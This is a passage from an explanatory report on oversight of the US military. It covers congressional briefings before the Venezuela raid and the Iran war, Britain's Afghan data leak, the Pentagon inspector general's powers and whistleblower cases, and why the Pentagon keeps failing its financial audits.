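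President Trump justified not telling Congress in advance by saying, "Congress has a tendency to leak" (Michigan Public, *Top Republicans praise Venezuela operation as some lawmakers question legal authority*, 2026). Johnson added that even gathering the Gang of Eight during the holidays would have attracted attention. Rubio later told senators that the raid depended on several conditions coming together at short notice, and that someone had leaked the plan. But he identified the leaker as a Pentagon contractor (Washington Examiner, *Rubio says Maduro capture was ‘trigger-based operation’*). The Office of Senator Bennet (2026) released a letter asking why the administration had privately consulted oil companies "before and after" the operation, in Trump's words. That phrase doesn't show that the companies knew about the raid.

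The covert action law probably didn't apply, because the administration never meant to hide the American role. In an article on the raid, Jacobson (2026) points instead to the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities. A separate rule on capture operations requires only written notice to the defence committees within 48 hours afterwards. An administration that wants to keep a raid secret can therefore follow the more specific rule and argue that consultation was not possible.

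The administration gave more notice before the war with Iran. Rubio briefed the Gang of Eight for an hour on 24 February 2026 and reached seven of the eight by telephone on the evening of 27 February, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* (2026). The Pentagon told the armed services committees only after the strikes had begun the next morning.

Those calls gave Congress little chance to influence the decision. Members of both parties had already planned a House vote for the following week on limiting military action against Iran, but the war began first (Michigan Public, *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers*, 2026). After the briefing on 24 February, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer publicly urged the administration to make its case to the nation, but he could go no further without revealing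 what he had heard. By June, both chambers had voted to end the war (Murray, *Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over his war in Iran*, 2026). In July, after a ceasefire of several months, Trump notified Congress that military action had restarted, according to CBS News (*Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers*, 2026).

### Britain's Afghan data leak

American law at least requires the president to tell legislators about covert action without being asked. A British case shows what can happen when a committee gets only the information it knows to ask for. In February 2022 someone at the Ministry of Defence mistakenly emailed out a spreadsheet with details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many of them because they had worked with British forces. The ministry discovered the leak in August 2023, when some of the details appeared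 on Facebook. It feared that the Taliban would use the list to find and kill people, so it went to court.

On 1 September a judge granted a "super-injunction", which banned reporting of the leak and of the court order. Ministers then set up a secret scheme to bring affected Afghans to Britain, at an expected cost of about £850 million. Parliament and the public learned of this only when another judge lifted the order on 15 July 2025.

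Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members and a legal right to see secret material, and it oversees the ministry's intelligence branch. The government never told it about the leak. When the leak became public, the committee objected that secrecy did not justify excluding it, since it exists to handle secret material, and demanded the intelligence assessments behind the case. The ministry did brief John Healey, then the opposition's defence spokesman, in December 2023, but the injunction bound him too. It stayed in force for another year after he became defence secretary in July 2024.

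The government's case for secrecy depended on how much danger the list added. A review that Healey commissioned concluded in 2025 that the Taliban already had plenty of information about people who had worked for the former Afghan government and its allies, so the list was unlikely to add much to the danger to those people. The judge, who had earlier warned that the order had created a "scrutiny vacuum", then lifted it. The fears may have been reasonable in 2023, but the committee could have asked in private for a fresh assessment long before 2025.

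The gap extends beyond Britain. *Parliamentary Oversight of Military Intelligence* (Jasutis, Fuior and Vashakmadze, 2020) surveyed parliaments in NATO countries and found that oversight was particularly weak over active intelligence operations and cross-border intelligence sharing. It describes a vicious circle in which legislators know little about military intelligence, so they pay it little attention and learn no more.

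### Fewer leaks or shared blame?

The best argument for small groups is that each extra person who knows a secret can reveal it, deliberately or by accident. A leak before a raid can get the soldiers taking part killed. But legislators can keep such secrets. The National (2026) reported that President Obama briefed the Gang of Eight before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. The raid still surprised him. The Iran calls are weaker evidence that legislators can keep secrets, since the American build-up in the region was already public.

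Supporters also expect officials to be more candid with a few trusted people. The interrogation briefings are strong evidence against relying on this. CIA officials misled small groups for years, and a small group without documents could not catch them.

Being briefed can also expose legislators to claims that they approved a programme. To show that Senator Jay Rockefeller had approved the CIA's interrogation programme, its defenders cited a March 2003 television interview in which he said the United States would be "very, very tough" with a captured terrorist. He had also said that the prisoner's treatment would be "proper", and there is no record that the CIA had yet briefed him on its methods. The agency's 2009 list of which legislators it had briefed, and when, named the wrong aide at one meeting. A legislator who kept no notes and brought no staff would struggle to dispute such a record.

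The risk of leaks justifies much tighter limits on who is briefed about a raid than about a programme that runs for years. Including staff in a telephone call hours before the first strike on Iran would have added little. But if each of the eight legislators could have brought one lawyer and one technical expert to the surveillance briefings, only 16 more people would have known about the programme, and Senator Rockefeller could have had it evaluated in 2003.

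## Inspectors general inside the defence department

An inspector general (IG) has a legal right to a department's records, whereas the Senate staff who studied the CIA's interrogation programme had to read its files on computers that the agency controlled. The Pentagon's IG has more than a thousand staff, but he works inside the department he investigates, and the president can dismiss him.

### What the law provides

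Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978 and extended it to the Defense Department in 1982. The president nominates the department's inspector general, subject to Senate confirmation. The act requires the president to choose someone for integrity and for skill in fields such as auditing, law or investigation, regardless of party. Nobody serving in the armed forces or the reserves can hold the post.

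The Secretary of Defense has only general supervision over the inspector general (IG) and may not stop an audit or investigation, except on a few subjects that touch on national security. The IG can demand the department's records and subpoena documents from contractors and other outsiders. Unlike most other federal inspectors general, the IG can also compel testimony from people outside the government, including retired officers. The IG can't subpoena serving federal employees to testify, so he relies on their duty to cooperate.

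The IG must report to the Secretary and Congress twice a year. Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026), a study of IGs across the Cabinet departments, sets out the timetable. The IG gives the report to the Secretary by the end of April or October, and the Secretary must send it to Congress, unedited, within 30 days. For "particularly serious or flagrant" problems, the act provides a faster route, the seven-day letter. The IG writes to the Secretary immediately, and the Secretary must forward the letter to Congress within seven days. IGs seldom send one, partly because threatening to do so often gets them what they want.

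The president can remove an inspector general but must first give both chambers of Congress 30 days' written notice. Congress added this requirement in 2008, and since 2022 the president has also had to give detailed reasons specific to the case.

The inspector general can only recommend discipline or policy changes, but his criminal investigators can take evidence to prosecutors. In October 2022 they referred the case of Admiral Robert Burke to the Justice Department, and in September 2025 a federal court sentenced him on bribery charges. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), the criminal investigators closed 261 cases between April and September 2025, many of them involving contractor fraud and other financial crimes. The office also audits the department's accounts. It investigated the assaults at the 1991 Tailhook convention of naval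 aviators.

### When the Secretary can stop an inquiry

The Pentagon's IG is less independent than most because of a special section of the act. It puts him under the Secretary's direct control when his work requires information about any of five subjects:

- sensitive operational plans
- intelligence
- counterintelligence
- other Pentagon offices' criminal investigations related to national security
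- other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security

The Secretary may block an audit, investigation or subpoena on these subjects if he decides that national security requires it. The IG then has 30 days to tell the armed services committees and other committees of Congress that the Secretary has used the power. The Secretary has another 30 days to give them his reasons.

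This makes it hard to stop an inquiry secretly, although the committees may still be unable to judge the reasons without seeing the material. The list covers much of what a defence department does in wartime. An inquiry into the farmer's killing, for example, might need the plan for the night search and the intelligence that led the squad to his house, so a Secretary who wanted to stop it could probably find grounds.

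A Secretary can also obstruct an inquiry without formally using this power, by answering slowly or incompletely. The IG must report such interference to Congress. In its report for April to September 2025, the office said the department had not tried to interfere with or delay its work, or to withhold records. This is useful evidence, but it comes from an acting IG whose predecessor the president had just dismissed.

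### Inspectors who answer to commanders

The army, navy and air force have their own inspectors general, who are usually serving officers. The most senior work for the civilian secretary and the military chief of their service. Below them, inspectors serve on the staffs of individual commanders, who receive their reports and decide what they inspect.

A commander's inspector is well placed to find out why a unit's vehicles keep breaking down. He knows the unit and can get a quick decision from someone with the authority to fix the problem. He is much less useful when a commander is at fault. If a company commander signed a false report about an operation, an inspector on the brigade staff would have to take the evidence to a brigade commander who may have praised that operation.

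The Pentagon's inspector general can take over a case from one of the military services or review how the service handled it. But the office depends on the services for most of the work, because they have inspectors almost everywhere the troops are.

### From a call to a finding

Suppose one of the soldiers who saw the farmer die contacts the Pentagon's hotline. Staff first decide whether the message contains an allegation someone can investigate. A report that a sergeant shot a bound prisoner would go to criminal investigators. A vaguer message that the unit's reports from the valley can't be trusted might go to the army's inspectors, who might pass it to someone much closer to the commander. The soldier's chance of being believed could depend on how he words his complaint.

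The DoW Office of Inspector General (2026) reports that the hotline received 22,341 contacts in what appears to be fiscal 2025, and that staff referred 9,609 cases for action, or 43 for every 100 contacts. Personal misconduct and ethics made up 31 percent of the allegations, personnel matters 22 percent, reprisal or restriction 15 percent and contracting 10 percent. The volume is somewhat higher than a few years ago. Air Force Times' *Pentagon recovered millions from contractors using tip line, report shows* (2022) reported more than 8,000 allegations and 3,485 new cases in the six months to March 2022.

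The Pentagon inspector general's office investigates few of these cases itself. It completed 16 investigations of senior officials' conduct, reprisal and restriction between April and September 2025. It completed 15 in the following six months, according to the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026). Three of the first 16 concerned alleged misconduct by senior officials, and investigators upheld none of them. These figures don't measure how often the hotline leads to a correction, because other offices do most of the work.

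Even an investigation that starts quickly can take nearly two years. Between 20 and 24 May 2024, the DoD Office of Inspector General received three anonymous complaints about Major General Antonio Aguto, who commanded the American group supporting Ukraine's armed forces. The office opened an investigation on 6 June but did not publish its report until 12 March 2026, after Aguto had retired (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2026).

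### Complaints of reprisal

The Military Whistleblower Protection Act of 1988 forbids reprisal, which is punishing service members for reporting wrongdoing. It also forbids anyone to restrict them from lawfully contacting Congress or an inspector general. A service member normally has a year to file a reprisal complaint. The inspector who investigates must be outside the immediate chain of command of both the service member and the accused.

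In reprisal cases, investigators ask four questions. Did the soldier make a report that the law protects? Did someone then take or threaten a harmful personnel action, or withhold a favourable one? Did that person know about the report? Would the same action have happened without the report? The last question is often the hardest to answer, because commanders have wide discretion over assignments and evaluations, and can usually find a real fault to cite when they give a whistleblower a mediocre evaluation.

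Restriction is easier to prove because the evidence may be a single sentence. In 2025 the office upheld a complaint against a navy captain at Pearl Harbor who had sent a junior officer a letter forbidding communication with "other entities" on certain matters, with no exception for Congress or an IG. It also found that an air force colonel's words and dismissive manner would have discouraged a reasonable service member from continuing to contact Congress.

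The office upholds few reprisal complaints, but the share depends on whether one counts all complaints or only those it fully investigates.

| Period | Cases counted | Upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2011 | Military reprisal complaints | Under 10 percent |
| After 2011 reforms | Civilian and contractor reprisal complaints to the Pentagon's IG | 7 of more than 1,300 |
| April to September 2025 | Reprisal investigations completed by the Pentagon's IG | 1 of 9 |
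| April to September 2025 | Restriction investigations completed by the Pentagon's IG | 2 of 4 |

The first two figures come from the watchdog group POGO's *Pentagon Watchdogs Rarely Side with Military Whistleblowers* and its analyst's testimony to Congress, *Testimony of POGO's Mandy Smithberger*. Smithberger also testified that the Pentagon's IG had dismissed 86 percent of military reprisal cases since 2011 without a full investigation. That was more than double the rate of the services' inspectors, whom many people consider less independent.

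Smithberger's comparison seriously challenges the idea that independence alone helps whistleblowers. But the two groups of inspectors may receive different cases, and a service inspector who opens a full investigation will not necessarily conduct a fair one. A less damaging explanation for the low rate is that, under the office's own guidance, a complaint fails unless it meets every part of the legal test. Settlements also do not count as findings of reprisal. The office settled 29 complaints in fiscal 2021, according to Whistleblower Network News' *DoD OIG Releases FY 2021 Whistleblower Program Data*.

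A better way to settle the argument would be to have investigators outside the Pentagon reinvestigate a random sample of dismissed complaints. If they upheld many of those complaints, it would mean the office was screening too harshly.

By law, an inspector general must finish a military reprisal investigation within 180 days or explain the delay. According to Whistleblower Network News, the average for military and contractor cases rose from 394 days in 2017 to 541 in 2018. About 85 percent of the investigations the inspector general's office closed in 2018 missed its goals. The GAO's *Opportunities Exist for DOD to Improve the Timeliness and Quality* found that some civilian employees had waited an average of 608 days in fiscal 2015, against a goal of 240. In 2016 the acting IG blamed the delays on a lack of money, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon's IG explains delays in whistleblower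 reprisal investigations* (2016).

Funding does not fully explain the shortcomings of the Pentagon's inspector general. His office is supposed to check the services' reprisal investigations, but in 2015 the GAO found that his system had no record of at least 22 percent of the investigations the GAO examined. In a sample of cases that had run past 180 days, the GAO found no evidence that the office had sent the required letters in about 47 percent (Government Executive, 2015).

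Even when the office upholds a soldier's complaint, little may happen. In 2024 it found that someone in a Georgia National Guard intelligence battalion had unlawfully restricted a service member's communications. The general heading the army's Human Resources Command closed the matter without acting against that person. As of September 2025, the responsible officials had still not resolved three earlier reprisal findings, two of them against contractors. People considering a complaint are likely to notice such outcomes.

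### The report on the Iran war

On 14 September 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general, Platte Moring, and the inspectors general of two other agencies published a report on the war with Iran. The report put the cost of the war up to 29 June at $33.4 billion. It confirmed that Iranian attacks had damaged or destroyed hundreds of structures at American bases in eight countries. It also counted four service members killed in July among the war's dead, although the administration had put them in a separate category.

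Hegseth and other officials had denied that the war was causing ammunition shortages. The finding that most embarrassed the administration was that it had caused "strategic inventory shortfalls", for which the report cited the Pentagon's own acquisition office. The report also described continuing bottlenecks in the production of rocket motors and explosives. President Trump called the claim of shortages "mostly fake news".

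Trump had appointed Moring, an inspector general (IG), and Hegseth had endorsed him, but Moring published facts that contradicted both men. In *Inspectors General Live!* (2026), Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who once headed the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law, argues that Moring did so because Congress required it. Under a statute first passed in 2013, the head of the council of federal IGs must name a lead IG for each overseas military operation that lasts more than 60 days. The lead IG then publishes a report every quarter.

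In 2019 Trump complained about the inspector general's quarterly reports and told Patrick Shanahan, then acting Secretary of Defense, to stop them. Glenn Fine, the acting inspector general, replied that the law required him to publish them, and he continued to do so. The White House pushed Fine out after other inspectors general chose him to lead oversight of pandemic spending, but the reports continued under his successors.

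The statute required a report but does not fully explain why it was candid, since Moring could have met the deadline with a bland document. The legal duty still made candour easier, because he did not have to decide to investigate the president's war. The Secretary's power to stop inquiries might have covered parts of the report, but Goldsmith thinks that is open to dispute, and the Secretary would have had to tell Congress about using it.

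The Pentagon has missed other reporting deadlines, such as the one for the Ukraine report. The quarterly war reports have been more reliable, probably because an inspector general has to write them and is not reporting on his own decisions. They also follow a schedule, so readers would notice if one were missing.

Before the Iran report appeared, Moring's office took on another subject on which Congress has struggled to get information from Hegseth. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the head of the IGs' council made Moring lead IG for Operation Southern Spear, the campaign that includes the boat strikes. In May 2026 the office began to evaluate how Southern Command, which runs military operations in Latin America, selects and strikes targets, according to the DoW Office of Inspector General. Such an evaluation can establish whether officers followed their own procedures, which is a narrower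 question than whether the strikes were lawful.

### The Secretary's Signal messages

In March 2025 Hegseth used Signal, a commercial messaging app, to discuss coming airstrikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Another official had accidentally added the editor of *The Atlantic* to the group chat, and the magazine published the messages. Roger Wicker and Jack Reed, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked the Pentagon's IG to investigate.

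Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement. Investigators could not get a full set of messages from the department, so they relied partly on those *The Atlantic* had published. In their December 2025 report, they found that he had sent the number of aircraft and the times of the strikes from his personal phone two to four hours before the attack. The information matched a secret military email. They concluded that sending it this way broke Pentagon rules and could have endangered the mission and the pilots.

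The report also noted that Hegseth had the authority to declassify the information. He called the result a "total exoneration", although the report had faulted his conduct. Several Democrats called on him to resign, but he kept his job. The report proposed no penalty for Hegseth and recommended only that Central Command review how it marks classified information. A separate report on messaging apps recommended better training for senior officials.

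The case shows how little an IG can do when the person at fault runs the department. If a colonel were at fault, the IG would normally send the findings to a superior who could impose discipline. Hegseth's only superior was Trump, who supported him. The investigation did give the public an authoritative account of what Hegseth had done, even though the IG was only acting and had not been confirmed by the Senate.

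The office has also investigated Lloyd Austin, Secretary of Defense under President Biden, a Democrat. On 10 January 2025 Robert Storch, then the IG, released a review of how the department had handled Austin's hospitalisations. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Administrative Investigations* lists the review among its published cases.

### Dismissals and new complaint rules

Two weeks later, Trump dismissed Storch and 16 other IGs. Leaders of the IGs' council questioned whether this was legal, because Congress had not received the required 30 days' notice, according to *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings* (Shane, 2025). Storch and seven others sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, reasoning that he could give notice and dismiss them again a month later.

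After the ruling, a president who ignores the notice rule appears to face no practical penalty. The rule can still delay a dismissal and make the president explain the decision, which may give Congress time to object.

By August 2026 Trump had dismissed 11 of the 13 inspectors general in Cabinet departments. The Partnership for Public Service found that the average Cabinet inspector general's office had 19 percent fewer staff than in December 2024. In the first half of fiscal 2026 these offices published on average 15 percent fewer audit reports and 25 percent fewer investigative reports than in 2020 to 2024.

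The Pentagon's inspector general issued 93 oversight reports and advisories between April and September 2025 and 71 in the next six months, a drop of 24 percent. This is weak evidence of a lasting decline, because the second period included the long government shutdown and auditors often finish work in September, when the fiscal year ends. The count also doesn't reflect the importance of each report, since an audit of seafood purchases counts as much as the report on the Iran war.

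Hegseth, still under investigation over his use of Signal, announced changes to the complaint system on 30 September 2025 in a speech to generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia. He promised "no more anonymous complaints" and no more repeat complainants. A memo issued that day told inspectors to assess a complaint's credibility within seven days and to close those without credible evidence. Some lawmakers in both parties feared that the administration's moves would discourage whistleblowers (Newhouse, 2025, *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence*).

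The Secretary had a fair point about delay. An unresolved complaint can hold up an innocent officer's promotion, and nobody should have to wait 541 days for an answer. But screening complaints within seven days favours people who already have documents. A soldier who saw a farmer die may have only his own account, and investigators might need more than a week just to find the radio logs. Anonymous complaints can also be correct, and anonymity matters most to people who would face reprisal if named. The Secretary can't repeal the statute that lets the Pentagon's inspector general receive complaints and protects complainants' identities, but soldiers may not know that their legal rights are wider than his speech suggested.

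### Can Congress make an inspector general independent?

The constitutional argument against independent IGs rests on Article II, which gives executive power to the president. Its supporters say that investigating executive agencies is part of that power, so the president must be able to direct and dismiss the people who do it. They also argue that voters can hold a president responsible for an IG's failures only if he has that control. The Justice Department raised a related objection in 1977, warning that the proposed act would give IGs conflicting duties to the president and Congress. In 1981 President Reagan dismissed every IG he had inherited, then reappointed several of them.

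The Supreme Court strengthened this argument in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). It sided with Trump over his dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, although Congress had allowed presidents to remove commissioners only for causes such as neglect of duty. The decision has little direct effect on IGs, because Congress had never limited the reasons for which a president could dismiss them. But it makes the notice rule easier to challenge, and perhaps also the ban on a Secretary stopping an audit. Goldsmith notes that the administration might have invoked *Slaughter* to restrain Moring regardless of what the Inspector General Act required.

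Defenders of independence for inspectors general (IGs) reply that IGs command no troops, make no policy and cannot prosecute anyone. They say IGs collect facts that Congress needs to write laws and budgets. This is a good answer when an IG is auditing a programme or writing a quarterly report, but a weaker one for the office's criminal investigators, who carry out searches and arrests much as other federal agents do.

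*Slaughter* has also narrowed the options for reform, because courts would now be unlikely to uphold a law that let presidents remove IGs only for specified causes. The House passed such a bill in 2021, but the Senate did not. *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that former leaders of the IGs' council proposed changes to the council itself in September 2026. The council had earlier asked Congress to give other IGs the power to compel testimony, which the Pentagon's IG already has. That reform would help investigators without restricting the president's power to dismiss IGs.

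Reforming the council matters partly because its head chooses the lead IG for each overseas operation. The administration blocked the council's fiscal 2026 funding, then backed down under pressure from Senate Republicans. In March 2026 the council's members elected Cheryl Mason as head, according to Government Executive (2026). Mason is the IG for the Department of Veterans Affairs and previously advised its current Secretary. That tie does not prove that she will favour the administration, and Moring's report shows that an IG with political ties can still embarrass his supporters.

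The council also has a committee, made up mostly of IGs, that handles complaints against IGs and their senior staff. IGs' offices also review one another's work. IGs know the job, but they may be reluctant to judge colleagues harshly. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse 2026) reports that in June 2026 the GAO found flaws in the system for overseeing IGs. Better oversight would help remove poor IGs, but a president could also use a complaints process to get rid of an effective one.

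Congress can still order an inspector general (IG) to produce a specific report by a certain date. It could require one within six months of any American strike that appears to have killed more than a set number of civilians. Under such a law, members seeking the facts about the school in Minab would not have had to wait for Hegseth to release the military's investigation. He could have tried to stop the IG on national security grounds, but he would have had to give Congress his reasons.

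## Department-wide financial audits and why the Pentagon fails them

Every year the Pentagon's inspector general must audit the whole department's accounts and report whether they are reliable. In November 2026 the department failed this audit for the ninth year in a row. Of the 24 large federal agencies that must produce audited accounts, only the Pentagon has never passed.

### What the auditors test

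A financial audit tests whether an organisation's financial statements give a fair picture of what it owns, owes and spends. Auditors check samples for errors or fraud large enough to mislead someone who relies on the figures. They don't assess whether a missile works or whether the Pentagon should have bought it.

Auditors can issue one of four opinions. The counts below come from the Department of War inspector general's guide, *The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (2026).

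| Opinion | What the auditor concludes | Parts of the Pentagon, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, or "clean" | The statements are fair in all important respects | 11 |
| Qualified | The statements are fair except for a major problem in one area | 1 |
| Adverse | The statements are not fair | 0 |
| Disclaimer | The evidence is too poor to support any opinion | 9 |

That year 22 parts of the department, such as the army's general fund, had their own audits, many of them by private accounting firms. One was halfway through a two-year audit and got no opinion. The department combined all the financial statements and removed transactions between its own parts. If the army buys a $1,000 pump from the navy, for example, the army's cost and the navy's income have to cancel out. The inspector general's staff then audited the combined statements, using the results of the separate audits and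 testing areas that had none. More than 1,600 auditors took part.

The department can fail its audit even when more than half of its parts pass, because the parts that fail are so large. In fiscal 2025, the parts that received disclaimers held at least 43 percent of the department's assets and 64 percent of its budgetary resources, according to *DOD Financial Management* (Khan 2026), testimony to Congress by a director at the GAO, Congress's audit agency.

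### From a truck to the balance sheet

Suppose the army buys a truck for $250,000 and enters it in its property system under the serial number 40702. A few years later the truck goes to a depot for repair, where a clerk types the number into a separate maintenance system as 4O7O2, with the letter O in place of each zero. The maintenance system treats it as a new vehicle. When accountants combine the records, the army appears to own two trucks, together worth $500,000.

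The truck is a made-up example, but army officials described this error in Reuters' *Too many trucks, too many zeros* (2026) and said it had made the army appear to own more vehicles than it did.

An auditor can detect a truck that exists only in the records by picking its record and asking to see the vehicle. To find trucks missing from the records, the auditor has to pick a vehicle in the motor pool and look for its record. The auditor also compares a truck's recorded value with its invoice. If the army has lost the invoice, the truck can fail the audit even if it is in its recorded location.

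Auditors need a complete list of transactions to sample from, and the Pentagon has been unable to produce one. Its payment records also have to match the Treasury's. More than 50 defence agencies and programmes share one Treasury account, and the department could not provide evidence for that account's opening balance.

When records disagree, accountants adjust them to match. In the last two quarters of fiscal 2025, the Pentagon made more than $859 billion in adjustments without the documents to justify them.

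Old software makes all this harder. The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026) reported 149 financial management systems, some built on 50-year-old code. DoW OIG counted 297 major systems for fiscal 2025. The two counts probably use different definitions, since the department planned to retire only 39 systems by the end of fiscal 2027, too few to explain the gap. New software doesn't always help. Brett Mansfield, the deputy inspector general for audit, said in a Department of War news story that parts of the department alter new systems to fit their old procedures, "negating the value of the system investment".

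### The missing F-35 parts

American and allied forces share a stock of F-35 fighter spare parts called the Global Spares Pool. The United States owns parts in it that contractors store and manage. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon fails (another) audit, restates 2028 goal to finally pass* (2025), the Pentagon left the pool out of its fiscal 2025 accounts, and auditors reported a material misstatement, an error large enough to mislead readers of the accounts.

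A part in the pool may move from a factory to a contractor's warehouse and then to a base abroad, and any record made along the way may belong to a contractor. The Pentagon had not entered the parts in its official property system, so auditors had no government list to compare with the parts in stock. DoW OIG gave the value of the programme's spare parts and equipment as "undetermined", so auditors knew that the accounts were wrong but couldn't say by how much.

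The department has the same trouble with other property that contractors hold. The inspector general found its efforts to carry out a plan to fix this "ineffective", according to DefenseScoop. By November 2026 the Pentagon had more than 300 of its contract auditors checking stock in warehouses around the world. Jules Hurst, its chief financial officer, said they were helping to close the gap between F-35 parts in the field and those on the books (Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026)).

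### Nine failures

The Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990 led to the Pentagon's first financial statements, and a 1994 law required audited accounts for the whole department from fiscal 1996. In 2001, after years of failure, Congress limited how much work auditors could do on statements that the Pentagon considered unreliable. This spared auditors from testing accounts that were bound to fail, but also removed much of the pressure to fix them. In 2009 Congress told the department to be ready for a full audit by September 2017.

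The first full audit covered fiscal 2018. Of 24 separate audits that year, 16 ended in disclaimers and six in clean opinions. Auditors reported 20 department-wide material weaknesses, flaws in financial controls serious enough that a large error could go unnoticed. The number rose to 28 by fiscal 2024, but Khan attributes the increase to more testing by auditors, not worse bookkeeping.

A falling count of weaknesses can be just as misleading. In fiscal 2025 the department-wide total dropped from 28 to 26. Auditors merged one of the two removed weaknesses into others. They closed the second, which concerned accounts for military aid and arms sales to foreign countries, after the Pentagon documented why those accounts did not belong in its statements. That settled a real accounting question but did not improve the tracking of trucks or spare parts.

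The individual findings behind these totals are a better measure of progress in fixing the problems. Auditors issued 2,485 findings in fiscal 2025, and 1,911 of them (77 percent) repeated findings from earlier years. Auditors had reissued 622 every year since 2018, and 929 had no date for a fix. Still, there were 427 fewer findings than the year before.

The 2026 result was the best so far. Hurst said that 14 of the department's 25 separately audited parts had passed, up from 11, and that those 14 held 56 percent of its assets and 86 percent of its liabilities. But the asset figure includes opinions the Pentagon doesn't expect until January and February 2027, according to its announcement as reported by Newsroom America. The Pentagon named only one new clean opinion that auditors had already issued, for a fund that pays for retirees' health care, so the count of 14 probably includes some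 pending results too.

Funds for military pensions and retirees' health care hold much of the assets in the accounts that pass. Auditors can check these funds' investments against Treasury records without having to count physical stock. The army, navy and air force own most of the weapons, and their main funds all received disclaimers in fiscal 2025.

### How the Marine Corps passed

The Marine Corps was the first military service to pass a financial audit, receiving a clean opinion for fiscal 2023, and it has passed every year since. It passed mainly by giving its auditors enough evidence that they did not have to rely on its weak controls.

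Auditors who trust a warehouse's controls can count a small sample of its stock and rely on the records for the rest. Otherwise they have to test the stock directly, which accountants call a substantive approach. The Marine Corps' auditors made more than 70 site visits and tested about 26 million assets, partly by physically counting equipment and ammunition. They spent two years on the first audit, which gave the Marine Corps time to correct its records during the audit.

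The method took a lot of staff time and left much of the underlying problem unsolved. The auditors still report seven material weaknesses, three of them in computer systems. A count can establish what was on the shelves on 30 September, but the records will start to become inaccurate the next day if clerks keep mistyping serial numbers.

The Marine Corps holds just over 1 percent of the Pentagon's assets. A reliable sample doesn't have to grow in proportion to the stock, so auditing the whole department wouldn't take a hundred times as many visits. But the army, navy and air force have far more kinds of equipment in more places, and Khan warns there may not be enough trained people to test it all.

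### The plan for 2028

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to obtain a clean audit opinion by 31 December 2028. The department now plans to apply the Marine Corps' method on a much larger scale. In fiscal 2027, it wants to pass an audit of a new combined working capital fund, which covers businesslike activities such as selling spare parts to the services. It wants a clean opinion on the whole department in fiscal 2028.

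Auditors will concentrate on the largest balances, including the $1.3 trillion of physical assets. The department will repair only some of its weak controls before the deadline. Hurst said modernising all the old systems within two years was "not feasible" (Vincent, 2026, *Major changes to Pentagon’s financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform*). Officials are instead copying data from about 70 important systems into a central store, the War Data Platform, where Palantir software checks whether each transaction has moved accurately between systems. They also use AI tools from Palantir and xAI to match records and gather documents for auditors.

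These tools suit some of the Pentagon's problems very well. Software that compares the army's two vehicle lists could flag the mismatch between 40702 and 4O7O2 within seconds, and the army wants to use machine learning to catch such errors before they reach the accounts. But software can't recreate a lost invoice or confirm that an F-35 part is on a shelf in Japan. An independent examination in 2026 found the platform's own financial controls sound, according to the Department of War. Even with sound controls, the platform will still copy wrong numbers from old systems.

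The number of separate audits will fall from 22 to 7, by the inspector general's count. The department itself had required 13 of the 15 audits that will end. Eight of those 13 produced clean opinions in fiscal 2025, so the cut doesn't simply hide failures. The other two cover the army's general and working capital funds, which both received disclaimers. Auditors will still test the army's records, but the public will no longer get a separate audit opinion on one of the largest services.

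A private accounting firm will take over the department-wide audit in fiscal 2027. The inspector general made this decision independently, according to the Department of War's *Coordinated Changes to DoW Financial Statement Presentation and DoW OIG*, although Hurst has presented it as the Pentagon's change of auditor. The distinction matters because it would be worrying if the department chose its own auditor. Mansfield (2026), in *Statement of Brett A. Mansfield*, told Congress that the inspector general's office would monitor the firm's work.

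Khan told the same hearing that the old approach had seemed unlikely to meet the deadline, and that the GAO had not assessed whether the new one was more likely to succeed (House Oversight Committee's *DOW Must Make Operational Changes to Pass a Financial Audit*). He is mainly concerned that the department will delay fixing key controls by at least two years. He also warns that people under pressure to pass might cut corners. The department could then meet the deadline and still give its managers unreliable figures for most of the year.

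### Failing an audit does not mean the money was stolen

A disclaimer means that auditors lacked the evidence to judge the accounts, which cover decades of accumulated property as well as a year's spending. News reports often describe a failed audit as missing money. In 2024, for example, Fox News reported that the Pentagon was "unable to fully account for its massive $824 billion budget", which many readers will take to mean that some of the money has vanished.

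The $859 billion of unsupported adjustments is the total value of corrections that accountants made without proper documents. Such a total can exceed the amount of money involved because it counts each adjustment separately. For example, an accountant who moves a $10 million entry to the wrong account and then moves it back has made $20 million of adjustments, although no cash has left the department.

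Accounts can also pass an audit despite fraud. Khan describes a contractor that secretly set up a second company, marked up the price of goods and resold them to the Pentagon, defrauding it of $48 million. If the goods arrived and the invoices matched the payments, the Pentagon's books could still have been accurate.

Poor records make theft easier to hide. If the Pentagon doesn't know how many parts should be in a warehouse, it may not notice when someone takes a few. It can't estimate how much fraud it suffers. In November 2026, its inspector general listed eliminating fraud and achieving a clean audit among the department's most pressing challenges (Sampson, 2026, *Watchdog flags fraud, failed Pentagon audit as defense priorities*).

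### Are the audits worth it?

The Pentagon expects to spend $1.7 billion supporting its audit in fiscal 2027, or about 0.1 percent of the $1.5 trillion budget the president has requested. The audits need to improve only a tiny share of the Pentagon's spending decisions to be worthwhile.

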